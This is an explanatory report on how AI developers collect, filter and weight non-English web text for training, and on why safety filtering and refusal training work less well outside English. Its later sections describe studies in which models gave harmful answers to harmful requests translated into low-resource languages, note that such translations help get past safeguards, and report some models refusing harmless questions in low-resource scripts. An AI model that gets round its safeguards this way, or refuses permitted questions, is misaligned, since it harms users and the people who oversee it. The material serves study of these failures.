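# How frontier AI developers curate non-English training data, and what it means for safety and governance

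## Where non-English training text comes from and who decides what stays

A large language model generates text by predicting, fragment by fragment, what comes next. It learns to do this from a corpus, a collection of text that can run to trillions of words. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public web supplies more of that text than any other source. Frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models, use web text in hundreds of languages. Data curation is the process of choosing which pages go into the corpus, and most of its tools were first built for English. These choices partly determine how a model answers a question in Swahili about an election or a vaccine.

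### One page's route into a corpus

If a news site in Mombasa publishes a Swahili article about a cholera outbreak, the article's most likely route into a model's training data is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which most open training corpora derive. Common Crawl lists Google's C4 and MADLAD-400 and Hugging Face's FineWeb among these corpora. *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the month's crawl collected 2.19 billion pages from 35.4 million registered domains in two weeks.

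Even a crawl of that size misses pages. Site owners can block the crawler, and the archive's coverage depends partly on its seed list, the addresses from which crawling starts. Since October 2024, the Common Crawl Foundation has asked speakers of languages other than English to suggest addresses for that list. Vaughan (2025), an engineer at the foundation, counted 67 contributors and a little over 4,700 new addresses, a small addition to an archive of billions of pages.

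If the crawler does reach the Mombasa article, it saves the whole page, including menus and cookie notices. Text extraction software then removes everything but the article. Many pages are dropped at this stage because they contain almost no prose. Across 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, Visokay and colleagues found that 58% of captured pages yielded at least 500 characters of main text.

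The next step is language identification, in which software labels the document with a language and a confidence score. A mistake here can be final. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the software has no label for a language, documents in that language are either lost or filed under another one. Developers also have to choose the minimum confidence score a document needs to be kept. For the FineWeb2 corpus, an open dataset in more than a thousand languages, the cut-off that produced the best Swahili model discarded almost 65% of the documents labelled as Swahili. Some discarded documents are noise or in another language, but a genuine article in an unusual register can be discarded too. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) describes language identification on web text as "far from solved". For many small languages, the software has been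 trained almost entirely on religious texts, so a football report or a forum post differs from most of its training data.

Deduplication comes next in FineWeb2, though many developers do it last. Software groups near-identical documents and keeps one from each group. If thirty sites have reprinted the cholera article, only one copy stays in the dataset.

The surviving copy then goes through quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that remove text judged useless for training, such as spam or gibberish. Typical rules measure how often words repeat, how long the average word is and how many lines end in punctuation. All of these vary by language (German words are long, Chinese words short), so a rule set for English can remove good text in other languages. A safety filter instead removes text because of the harm a model could learn from it. Penedo and colleagues chose their filters by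 training small models on the filtered text and comparing test scores, so these are quality filters. The closest thing to a safety filter they describe is a blocklist of adult web addresses. A fluent Swahili article that recommends a false cure for cholera would pass, because its word lengths and punctuation are normal.

Finally, the developer decides how much of each language's cleaned text to include in the pretraining mixture. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), for example, was a project that gave existing models further training on African languages. Its three web corpora held about 2.9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Swahili, but the mixture capped each language, including English, at about 1.07 billion. Amharic fell just short of the cap, so the developers used its text twice. Bemba, a Zambian language, had only 1.5 million tokens, which they repeated five times.

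*Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (DatologyAI, 2026) reports a commercial general-purpose mixture in which 13 non-English languages, drawn from FineWeb2, together made up under 8% of the tokens. The resulting corpus formed part of the training data for Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model. Swahili is not one of the 13 languages, so the Mombasa article could have passed every earlier stage and still been left out of that part of the training data.

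### What happens to the text in training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts text from the corpus, and after each batch the training software adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to improve its predictions. Nobody marks individual statements as true or false, so if most Swahili documents about cholera contain the same error, the model is likely to repeat it when writing about cholera in Swahili.

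Post-training follows pretraining and uses a much smaller, selected set of data: example answers written by people, comparisons between good and bad replies, and examples of requests to refuse. It shapes how the model answers and which requests it declines. Retrieval is separate from both stages. When a user asks a question, a search system finds documents and gives them to the model along with the question, without changing the model's parameters.

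A developer who finds harmful text in a corpus can remove it before pretraining, so that the model never learns from it, or correct the model's behaviour in post-training. Post-training makes the unwanted answer less likely, but what the model absorbed may remain in its parameters and can resurface when a question comes in a form or language that the correction did not cover. This risk is greater outside English, because a correction that works in English may not carry over to a language such as Hausa. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) observes that most AI safety research has concentrated on English.

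Removal has its own weaknesses. It happens early, so a developer who regrets it later has to train again. A model can also learn a removed document's claims from other documents, including ones in other languages. DatologyAI's experiments suggest how readily learning transfers between languages. The company trained small models on half English and half another language, then improved only the English half. Scores in the other language rose in 12 of 13 cases, by 3.9% on average in relative terms. The models had no post-training, so the gain came from the pretraining text alone. The tests measured school-style knowledge and reading comprehension, not whether propaganda or dangerous instructions transfer as easily. Still, a developer can't assume that cleaning the Swahili text will determine what the model says in Swahili. Retrieval weakens removal further, since a search can bring an excluded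 page back into the conversation.

### How much text each language has

A low-resource language is one with little usable digital text, however many people speak it. Swahili, the standard example, has between 71 and 106 million speakers and 2,400 megabytes of text in MADLAD-400, according to *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset for African languages. Hausa has 77 million speakers and 630 megabytes, or about eight bytes per speaker. Shona has slightly more text than Zulu, though it has 11 million speakers and Zulu has 27 million.

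Researchers define high- and low-resource languages differently. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) calls a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Swahili, Urdu, Tamil and Javanese are all low-resource by this measure. Bengali is medium-resource, but it is classed as low-resource in MultiJail, a safety test set that the same paper describes. A language with plenty of text can still lack annotated text, the hand-labelled examples that developers need to train and test a filter. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) argues that this is the case for Persian, which accounts for 0.70% of the web pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl.

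English dominates the supply. When Hugging Face built FineWeb, its English corpus, from almost a hundred Common Crawl snapshots, about 40% of all documents passed its threshold for English. Every other language shares the remaining 60%, along with whatever English the software failed to recognise and pages too garbled to label. The proportion has held up since. English was the main language of 41.06% of pages in the March 2026 crawl, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, and of 40.58% in July. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) sets a slightly different set of page shares beside each language's share of the world's speakers:

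| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 |

German has about as many pages as Chinese but roughly a ninth as many speakers. Page counts are only a rough guide to the amount of text, because pages vary widely in length. The counts also depend on the labelling software, which probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, as *M-GATE* warns, and they record only the main language of each page. Visokay and colleagues instead counted every language that the software detected on pages with enough text to analyse. In August 2026, 35.9% of those pages were in English only, 37.3% had no English, and 25.0% mixed English with other languages. These shares have changed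 by only a few percentage points since 2019.

The non-English part is just as lopsided. Azime and colleagues found that Russian makes up 13.3% of the documents in FineWeb2 and French 7%, while all African languages together make up less than 0.5%. People in Africa speak more than 2,000 languages. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 have at least 10,000 documents.

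AI systems now write some of this text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that by August 2026, 17.0% of pages without English contained text that an AI system had written or edited, compared with 32.8% of English-only pages. The non-English figure is less reliable because the researchers ran only one detector on those pages. They ran two on English pages, but the second caught just 15% of the AI-written text in a multilingual test. Developers therefore have weaker tools for filtering AI-written text out of a Swahili corpus than out of an English one.

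### A safety problem and a governance problem

The safety problem is that a model may learn harmful, false or politically controlled material in languages its developer cannot read well. The main obstacle to catching this material is finding enough people to read it. To build CommonLID, a test set covering 109 languages, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues recruited more than eighty volunteers and offered them co-authorship, but only 12.9% of the lines had a second annotator. Those volunteers only had to recognise which language a line was in. Judging whether an article is false or repeats a government's position also requires knowledge of the country, and a corpus holds millions of articles.

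Several terms describe the different ways governments influence the press. State-affiliated media are outlets that a government owns, funds or runs, whether or not it controls what they publish. The State Media Monitor, a database of such outlets, classifies them by editorial freedom. The government controls the editorial line of a state-controlled outlet, while an independent public broadcaster, such as the BBC, takes public money but decides its own coverage. Waight and colleagues (2026) studied how state-coordinated media changes models' answers. They use the term for text that a state scripts or selects and that many outlets then publish. Some of these outlets aren't state-owned, so a list of state-owned websites would miss their copies.

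In English, state-affiliated outlets account for only 0.2% to 0.5% of the pages in FineWeb, depending on the crawl, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of state media articles. English has many other publishers, but a smaller language may have few, and the risk of state influence grows where most of its speakers live under one government. Researchers call a country language-exclusive when at least 70% of a language's speakers live there. In such cases, one state's press laws and budgets can shape much of what is published in the language, and therefore much of what a model can learn from it.

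The governance problem is that a few companies decide which sources will represent a language to everyone who uses their models, usually without publishing the decision. Open corpora show that publication is possible. Penedo and colleagues released their code, their thresholds and a version of FineWeb2 from before the filtering, so a Swahili speaker in Nairobi can check what the filters removed and object. Outsiders have to infer what went into a proprietary model. Azime and colleagues found that proprietary models beat open ones on African languages and could only suggest that the companies may have better or more extensive training data.

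Some of these decisions are made earlier, by people who build language identification tools and never saw themselves as deciding anything about Swahili. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that the builders of several of the most popular tools have not released their training text. A company that adopts such a tool also inherits its blind spots, and may not know which documents it has lost.

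## Sorting and cleaning web text in a thousand languages

FineWeb2 is an unusually good case for studying how developers clean text in languages they can't read, because Penedo and colleagues published the experiments behind each decision. They began with 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to April 2024 and finished with five billion documents. They lacked the computing power to test every step in a thousand languages, and many of those languages have no suitable tests, so they tested in nine: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. For each decision they ran an ablation, a comparison of small models whose training text differed only in that step.

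### Labelling the language

The pipeline identifies languages with GlotLID, which has labels for 1,880 languages, compared with 176 for the tool Hugging Face had used for its English corpus. In the ablations, GlotLID's labels led to better models in the test languages with more text and slightly worse ones in those with less. Penedo and colleagues chose it anyway for its coverage. GlotLID also has labels for common kinds of junk, which keeps garbled pages from being mislabeled as a real language.

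Earlier corpora applied one confidence cut-off to every language: 0.7 in mC4, a 2021 corpus in 101 languages, and 0.5 in CC-100. But a labeller is less sure of a language that has a close relative, even when the page is perfectly good. Arabic and Russian models did best with cut-offs above 0.8, and Swahili models with one of about 0.3. Penedo and colleagues therefore calculate a separate cut-off for each language from the scores of all documents with that label:

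cut-off = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}}

As a hypothetical example, if a language's scores have a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the cut-off is 0.85. If the median is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.30, the subtraction gives 0.20, which the formula raises to 0.30. For most of the nine languages, the formula's cut-off fell within the range that had produced the best models. The formula assumes that most documents under a label are really in that language, which isn't true for many small languages.

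### Removing copies

FineWeb2 next removes near-identical documents with a method called MinHash, which breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words. Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so MinHash instead computes 112 short fingerprints per document, in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as copies if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If two documents share a fraction *s* of their combined five-word runs, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. The chance is about 5% when they share half their runs, 77% when they share three quarters and over 99.9% when they share nine tenths. This removes lightly edited reprints but keeps articles by different reporters on the same event.

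The method requires splitting text into words, which is hard in Chinese or Thai because writers don't put spaces between them. Penedo and colleagues collected word-splitting tools for as many languages as they could and, for each remaining language, used the tool of its closest relative. A poor match also affects the later filters, since many of them count words.

### Fitting the quality filters to each language

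One of the simplest quality filters removes documents with fewer than two stopwords, the common words that almost any real prose contains. Penedo and colleagues built the stopword lists automatically from word frequencies, mostly in text from Wikipedia and GlotLID's training data. In some languages, Wikipedia contained so much English that English words got onto the list, and the researchers had to correct for this.

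The other rules need numerical limits, such as a maximum average word length. Penedo and colleagues trained 207 models to compare several ways of converting the English limits to other languages, and no single method worked best for every rule. For rules about features such as line endings, the best limit would remove the most extreme 10% of the language's own Wikipedia. For rules about features such as word length, it removed the same share of text as the English rule removes from English. For repetition, they set the limit as many standard deviations from the language's average as the English limit is from the English average.

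These methods adapt to a language's grammar and spelling. But two of the three groups of rules use Wikipedia as the standard for normal writing, so text that reads very differently from an encyclopedia, such as transcribed speech, is more likely to fail them.

### When most of a corpus is in the wrong language

Even a very accurate language labeller can fill a small language's corpus with text in other languages. In a hypothetical crawl of 100 million documents, 10,000 are in the target language. The labeller correctly identifies 99% of these (9,900), but it also wrongly applies the label to 0.1% of the other 99,990,000 documents (99,990). The resulting corpus has 109,890 documents, of which only about 9% are in the target language.

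In general, if a language makes up a share *p* of the crawl, the labeller finds a share *r* of it, and a share *f* of everything else gets the label by mistake, then the correct share of the corpus is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The same labeller applied to a language with 4% of the crawl would produce a corpus that is almost 98% correct. The error rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in 90,000 for the small language's corpus to be even 90% correct. Accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of documents per language does not reflect this difference.

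For *Quality at a Glance*, an audit of earlier corpora, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to read samples of up to 100 lines from 205 single-language parts of five public datasets. Fifteen samples contained no correct text, and 87 were less than half correct. Three of the datasets consisted of translated sentence pairs, where a wrong translation also counted as an error. In the two datasets of ordinary text, OSCAR and mC4, 20 of 99 samples were less than half correct. The volunteers concentrated on the smallest languages, so these figures don't describe the datasets as a whole.

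Many of the errors came from languages that the labeller had no label for. Much of the mC4 text labelled Shona was Kinyarwanda, another Bantu language, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, from Ghana. Developers had missed such errors partly because they measured quality across whole datasets. Across the audited languages, 72% of mC4's sentences were correct if each language counted equally, but 93% if each counted in proportion to its size. The second figure is higher because more than 63% of mC4's sentences are in its eight largest languages, all of which are nearly clean.

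In one dataset, relabelling the text with a stronger tool raised the share of the Lingala text that was correct from 8% to 80%, but it also discarded half of the genuine Lingala sentences. Reading a sample takes less work, and the reader doesn't always need to know the language. On one of the translation datasets, people who didn't know the language agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time about whether a line was correct, which is enough to discover that a corpus is mostly gibberish or English.

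FineWeb2 is newer and has far more labels, but Penedo and colleagues still ran into the base-rate problem. They report that text in a larger related language sometimes makes up more than 90% of a small language's corpus. To address this, they list words for each language that are common in it and rare elsewhere. A document that contains none of them is probably in another language. By this measure, roughly a third of about 1,900 languages had contamination above 10%. For those languages, the pipeline drops documents that fail the test unless the web address points to the language, for example through a country's domain ending. They added this exception because some lists were too short and strict, especially for English-based pidgins. Native speakers checked three languages by hand, and the share of documents in the right language rose by almost 30% in some cases. No comparable check exists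 for the hundreds of other filtered languages.

### Bringing some copies back

When the pipeline removes duplicates, it records how many copies each surviving document had. Penedo and colleagues noticed that this number predicted quality. In most of the languages they checked, documents with a moderate number of copies failed the later filters least often, while documents that appeared only once and the most heavily copied ones failed more often than average.

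They used it to decide how many times to include each document in the training text, a step they call rehydration. Documents in the group with the lowest failure rate appear ten times, those in groups with above-average failure rates appear once, and the rest fall in between. If the average failure rate were 50% and the lowest 30%, documents in a group at 40% would appear five or six times. Rehydration generally improved test scores, even in languages where removing duplicates had done little.

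The method measures how widely a text was copied but not why. It can give the same weight to a recipe that readers liked and a ministry's press release that dozens of newspapers had to print. Test scores wouldn't reveal the difference, because the tests measure reading comprehension, general knowledge and common sense. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't measure bias.

### How well the whole pipeline works

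Penedo and colleagues tuned the pipeline on nine languages, then tested it on five others (German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese and Vietnamese). FineWeb2 produced better models than earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of the 14 languages. In some, a dataset that specialists had built for that language did better still, so automatic adaptation hasn't replaced people who know the language.

Fourteen languages are also a small and favourable sample of more than a thousand. The researchers could include only languages with reliable tests and enough text to train a model. Labelling fails most often for languages with neither, and nobody has measured whether the pipeline helps with those.

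### Teaching a classifier what "quality" means

Stopwords and word lengths are weak indicators of whether a document is worth training on, so some developers also use a quality classifier, a small model that scores every document, and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, trained one for each of 20 languages in FineWeb2.

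They used examples to define the structured, knowledge-rich text they wanted. The good examples, up to 80,000 per language, were exam questions, conversations with chatbots, and pairs of instructions and answers, many of them written by AI systems. The bad examples were random FineWeb2 documents, on the assumption that most web pages are neither well structured nor informative. In one version of the method, an existing multilingual model converts the first 512 tokens of each document into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar content get similar embeddings. A small neural network then learns to distinguish the embeddings of good examples from those of bad ones.

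Billion-parameter models trained on the filtered text matched the unfiltered baseline on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, after as little as 15% of the training tokens. Scores on other tests also rose. The MMLU result needs some caution because the classifier's examples of good text included translated MMLU questions, so it favours pages that resemble the test even if no test material enters the corpus. Messmer and colleagues recognised the risk of such contamination and examined its effect.

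They stopped at 20 languages because the supply of documents falls quickly after that, and keeping a tenth of a small corpus leaves too little to train on. Smaller languages also lack good examples, and two 2026 studies from the same laboratory tried to get around this by transferring a classifier from one language to another.

In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to select French text. A model trained on that text averaged 41.5% on French tests, against 40.9% with a classifier trained on French and 39.5% with no classifier. The Nordic classifier clearly worked on French, but its 0.6-point lead over the French one could be chance, because retraining a classifier on a different random sample could shift French scores by 0.8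 points. Turki and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the classifier had learned something general about informative writing or merely how to spot the formatting of Wikipedia articles and chatbot answers, which looks similar in every language.

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a multilingual quality classifier without examples of good text in languages other than English. The researchers machine-translated about five million web documents from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with existing English classifiers, and trained a new classifier to predict those scores from the original text. Models trained on the text it selected did about as well as models trained on text selected by the best earlier multilingual classifier. For languages outside the 100,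 the researchers compared the classifier's scores with those of three large language models. The scores agreed to some extent in nearly every language they tried, which suggests that the English criteria carry over, though it doesn't show that speakers of those languages would choose the same documents.

### What the classifier throws away

A developer who keeps the top 10% discards 90% of the text that passed every earlier filter. In the experiments by Turki and colleagues, the French classifier raised scores on most tests but lowered them from 48.8% to 47.5% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The classifier probably discards text about ordinary life because such text looks little like an exam question.

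When Turki and colleagues raised the share of text they kept from 10% to 15%, with a classifier trained on many languages, the French HellaSwag score rose from 49.6% to 51.4%, and the score on INCLUDE, a test built from local school and professional exams, rose from 42.2% to 47.3%. Arabic, which has less text, did best when they kept 56%. Keeping only the top 10% and repeating it ten times gave worse results. A cut-off that suits English can therefore remove a lot of useful text in other languages.

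It is harder to establish whether these classifiers also remove local culture. Sabolčec and colleagues tested models with eight billion parameters on CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs in different countries. The model whose classifier had learned from all the languages scored 61.6%, against 59.3% for one whose classifier had seen only English text. They concluded that adapting an English classifier doesn't in itself introduce cultural bias if the original classifier has none, but whether the original is unbiased is much of what a critic would dispute. They didn't report this test for a model trained on the same data without any quality classifier, so the result can't show whether selecting for "quality" reduces cultural knowledge. The filtered text also made up less than 1% of each model's pretraining data, which would tend to hide any effect.

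Like the simpler rules, these classifiers don't check whether a document is true. They select for structure, so they can score a conspiracy theory written like a textbook chapter above an accurate but rambling forum post about a local flood. Sabolčec and colleagues mention filtering for toxicity only as a possible future use of their method.

### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the model's tokenizer gave outsiders an indirect view of the company's data. A tokenizer is software that splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary so that a model can read it. The developer builds this vocabulary from a large sample of text, starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token. A long phrase becomes a single token only if it occurs extremely often in the sample.

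Within days of GPT-4o's release, Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, listed its longest Chinese tokens. Most came from spam and pornography sites, according to the AI Incident Database's *GPT-4o's Chinese Tokens Reportedly Compromised by Spam and Pornography*. The longest meant "free Japanese porn video to watch", according to an *MIT Technology Review* article reprinted there. Experts told the magazine that inadequate data cleaning was the likely cause. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions before publication.

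Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the problem in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. Six experts labelled the more than 1,600 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that have at least three Chinese characters. The preprint counts 219 tokens for sexual content and 459 for online gambling, together more than 40% of the total, but the abstract of the published conference version puts the share at more than 23%. The lower figure is safer to cite, and it is still far above the preprint's figures for Alibaba's Qwen models (1% of long Chinese tokens) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.17%), even though those figures use a broader definition of pollution that also covers unofficial games and free-video sites.

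Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much spam the underlying text contained, based on the fact that more frequent phrases enter the vocabulary earlier. On the Chinese part of mC4, their method gave 3.1%, while a check of the text itself gave 2.1%. For GPT-4o, they estimated that pages mentioning one Japanese pornographic actress made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training text. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that figure, and the mC4 test suggests the method is good only for rough magnitudes.

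Their example from mC4 shows how such text can get past a filter. The page contained an ordinary Chinese news article with spam above and below it, and the name of one gambling game appeared 67 times. A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents would either discard the article or keep the spam.

A developer can build the tokenizer from one set of text and train the model on a cleaner one, so a polluted vocabulary doesn't prove that GPT-4o learned from the same spam. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* quotes a second *MIT Technology Review* article, which located the pollution specifically in the tokenizer's data. GPT-4o correctly explained 88% of normal Chinese tokens but only 44% of the polluted ones, and often failed even to repeat the polluted ones. This could mean OpenAI removed the spam before pretraining, so the model rarely saw those tokens. It is also consistent with the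 spam being present in pretraining and absent from post-training, which Zhang and colleagues think is what happened, because a polluted token in the question tends to bring out related ones in the answer.

Cleaning the corpus later doesn't repair the vocabulary. OpenAI reused the same vocabulary in o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, and Zhang and colleagues found it in GPT-5 in August 2025, fifteen months after Cai published his list.

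## Filtering harmful content in languages other than English

The two main defences against harmful material, safety filters before pretraining and refusal training afterwards, tend to work less well in languages other than English. But the most cited measurements of that gap are nearly three years old, and its cause is still disputed.

### How large the gap is

*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese. Both figures come from one of the 207 earlier studies reviewed in this position paper.

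For *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 in late 2023. They machine-translated a set of harmful English requests into 18 languages, translated the replies back, and had GPT-4 label each one harmful, harmless or irrelevant. In nine high-resource languages, including Chinese, Russian and Turkish, 0% to 2% of replies were labeled harmful. In nine low-resource languages, the rate ranged from 25% in Halh Mongolian to 38% in Igbo, with an average of 30%. Shen and colleagues give 35% in their introduction, somewhat above that average. The GPT-4 results don't include English, so the 1% figure describes other high-resource languages.

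The harmful rate also excludes irrelevant replies, such as nonsense or a repetition of the question. In Hausa, 76% of replies were relevant and 32% of those were harmful, so about 24% of all requests got a harmful reply. The same calculation for all nine low-resource languages gives about 22%. The gap is still very large, but measuring it relied on machine translation in both directions and on an AI judge, because the researchers couldn't afford a high-quality human evaluation.

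Lucas and colleagues say the figures need independent replication. Their paper nevertheless opens with a claim about what GPT-5 writes in Javanese, citing a study by Shen and colleagues that tested GPT-4. The 35% figure is therefore evidence about a 2023 model and shouldn't be applied to current ones.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a newer but smaller test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model Meta released in 2024. The model gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 English prompts and to 35 of the 375 prompts (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance. The model gave between five and eight unsafe answers in each of the five languages, which is too small a difference to rank them. The test again used machine translation and an automatic judge, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers. The rate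 is lower than Shen and colleagues found for GPT-4, but the two studies used different models and prompts, so they can't establish a trend.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten leading models in 12 South Asian languages with 6,000 prompts about caste, religion, gender, health and politics. The share of safe answers varied by more than 17% across languages. Some models refused harmless questions in low-resource scripts, while others failed to flag unsafe text. Other researchers have found that safeguards are easier to get past in low-resource languages.

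Few safety tests focus on the languages where the problem is probably worst. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) found that only seven of 27 safety benchmarks did. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies and found that 89.7% of the datasets included at least one language from the best-resourced group, while 7.7% included one from the least-resourced group. Many studies relied entirely on automatic translation, which misses insults and rumours that have no English original.

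Evaluators can also mistake a model's poor command of a language for unsafe behavior. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that when a model writes freely in a language it barely knows, broken grammar can distort its safety score. The paper's remedy is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to a set of fixed answers.

### Why models are less safe in some languages

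One explanation for the gap is that pretraining data contains too little text in some languages. Another is that post-training concentrates on English. Some researchers also blame reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training so that it learns to produce higher-scoring ones. If a reward model can't distinguish good Hausa answers from bad ones, its scores won't help the model improve in Hausa.

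Shen and colleagues tried to separate these causes with Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. Before post-training, it gave harmful answers to 77.4% of harmful requests in five high-resource languages and 80.4% in five low-resource ones. After Meta's post-training, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%. Nearly all of the gap appeared in post-training, which fits the view that post-training favours English, although Meta didn't disclose which languages its safety data covered.

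To test whether the same safety training in every language would close the gap, Shen and colleagues translated one set of safety examples into all ten languages and fine-tuned the original model on them. The rate of harmful responses fell to 57.4% in the high-resource languages and 70.6% in the low-resource ones. Fine-tuning on a single high-resource language helped only other high-resource languages, while using a single low-resource language helped neither group. They concluded that the root cause is a shortage of pretraining text in low-resource languages, which limits how much a model can learn from safety examples in those languages.

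However, the experiment doesn't fully rule out a post-training cause. Machine translation into Kamba, a Kenyan language, is probably much worse than into Spanish, so the quality of the examples varied across the ten languages even though each had the same number. When Shen and colleagues tested their explanation by starting from a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, harmful rates fell by only 2.4 percentage points in both groups, and the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points.

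Evidence from models' internal representations is also ambiguous. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that representations of harmful prompts in low-resource languages connected only weakly to those involved in English safety behaviour. This could explain why English safety training doesn't carry over well, but the evidence is correlational, and either limited pretraining in those languages or English-centred post-training could produce the pattern. *All Languages Matter* (2023) did find signs of carry-over in early chatbots, though not enough to make safety training in other languages unnecessary.

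The case against reward models is weaker than Lucas and colleagues suggest. They write that reward models are right only 49–50% of the time in low-resource languages, which is about chance for a choice between two answers. That figure comes from one reward model that Shen and colleagues trained on translated data. The same model scored 63.3% in high-resource languages. Lucas and colleagues also cite *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which tested reward models in 23 languages other than English and found much smaller losses. Reward models that ask a chatbot to compare answers lost 3% on average, and other types lost more than 8%. None of the ten best was near chance in any language. The test didn't include Hausa, Igbo or Javanese, so reward models may still fail in those languages, but its results don't support the 49–50% figure. Reward models also can't be the whole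 explanation, because the fine-tuning that left a 13.2-point gap didn't use one.

It seems most likely that a model's weak command of a language limits what post-training can achieve, and that post-training then supplies too few good examples in that language. Better pretraining data could help with the first problem. In Shen and colleagues' test, GPT-4 gave a relevant reply to 65–82% of requests in low-resource languages, compared with at least 98% in the other languages tested, and more good text should narrow that difference. But before post-training, Llama 2 answered harmful requests about as readily in languages with plenty of text as in languages with little, so a developer who adds clean Hausa text still needs safety examples written in Hausa to teach the model to refuse.

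Developers remove harmful documents from pretraining data to limit what a model knows how to do, whether or not it would refuse a harmful request.

### Word lists, classifiers and translation

A blocklist, the simplest safety filter, rejects or flags documents that contain certain words. It needs little enough computation to run on billions of pages, but its effectiveness depends heavily on the language. In Swahili, for example, the dictionary form of "to kill" is *kuua*, but a threat or a news report is more likely to contain *wataua* ("they will kill") or *ameua* ("has killed"). A list that matches only whole words would need an entry for each form. A longer list still wouldn't distinguish threats from court reports or survivors' testimony, which contain the same words.

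Toxicity classifiers are designed to take context into account when scoring text. Developers train them on examples that people have labelled as hateful, threatening or harmless. Labelled examples are scarce in most languages, so a developer may use a classifier trained mainly on English and hope that it works in other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites another 2026 study, which found that English-centred safety classifiers were much less accurate on prompts fully adapted to African languages.

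Accuracy can drop even within English. Lucas and colleagues tested 20 safety classifiers on standard American English and 50 other English dialects. The classifiers were right 82.8% of the time on the standard variety and 67.1% on the others. Fine-tuning on dialect examples raised accuracy to 97.4% and reduced the overall gap to at most 0.2 points, although the classifiers still missed more harmful text in six of the dialects. Lucas and colleagues argue that these remaining differences support their claim that thin pretraining is the main problem. But the result also shows that suitable labelled examples can close most of the accuracy gap after pretraining, at least when the classifier already handles the language well.

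A developer can avoid collecting labels in every language by translating documents into English and classifying the translations. Lucas and colleagues object that translation is slow and expensive, loses cultural context and produces unnatural text that a classifier may misjudge. They are discussing filters that check a chatbot's conversations, where delay matters more than it does when cleaning a corpus. The method that Sabolčec and colleagues used for quality filters, which translates only a sample of documents, could reduce the cost, but it would also copy any errors that translation introduces.

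Those errors matter most when a language has its own code words. Before and during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, extremist broadcasters called Tutsi people *inyenzi*, or cockroaches. An accurate English translation of a short Kinyarwanda text using the word could look like advice about pests. Only someone who knows the history would recognise it as incitement, so a classifier would need examples labelled by people with that knowledge.

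### Removing dangerous technical knowledge

Some text is dangerous because of the skills it teaches, even if its tone is neutral. Researchers have tested filters for this kind of text more thoroughly than most other filters, mainly by comparing a model trained on filtered data with one trained on the full data.

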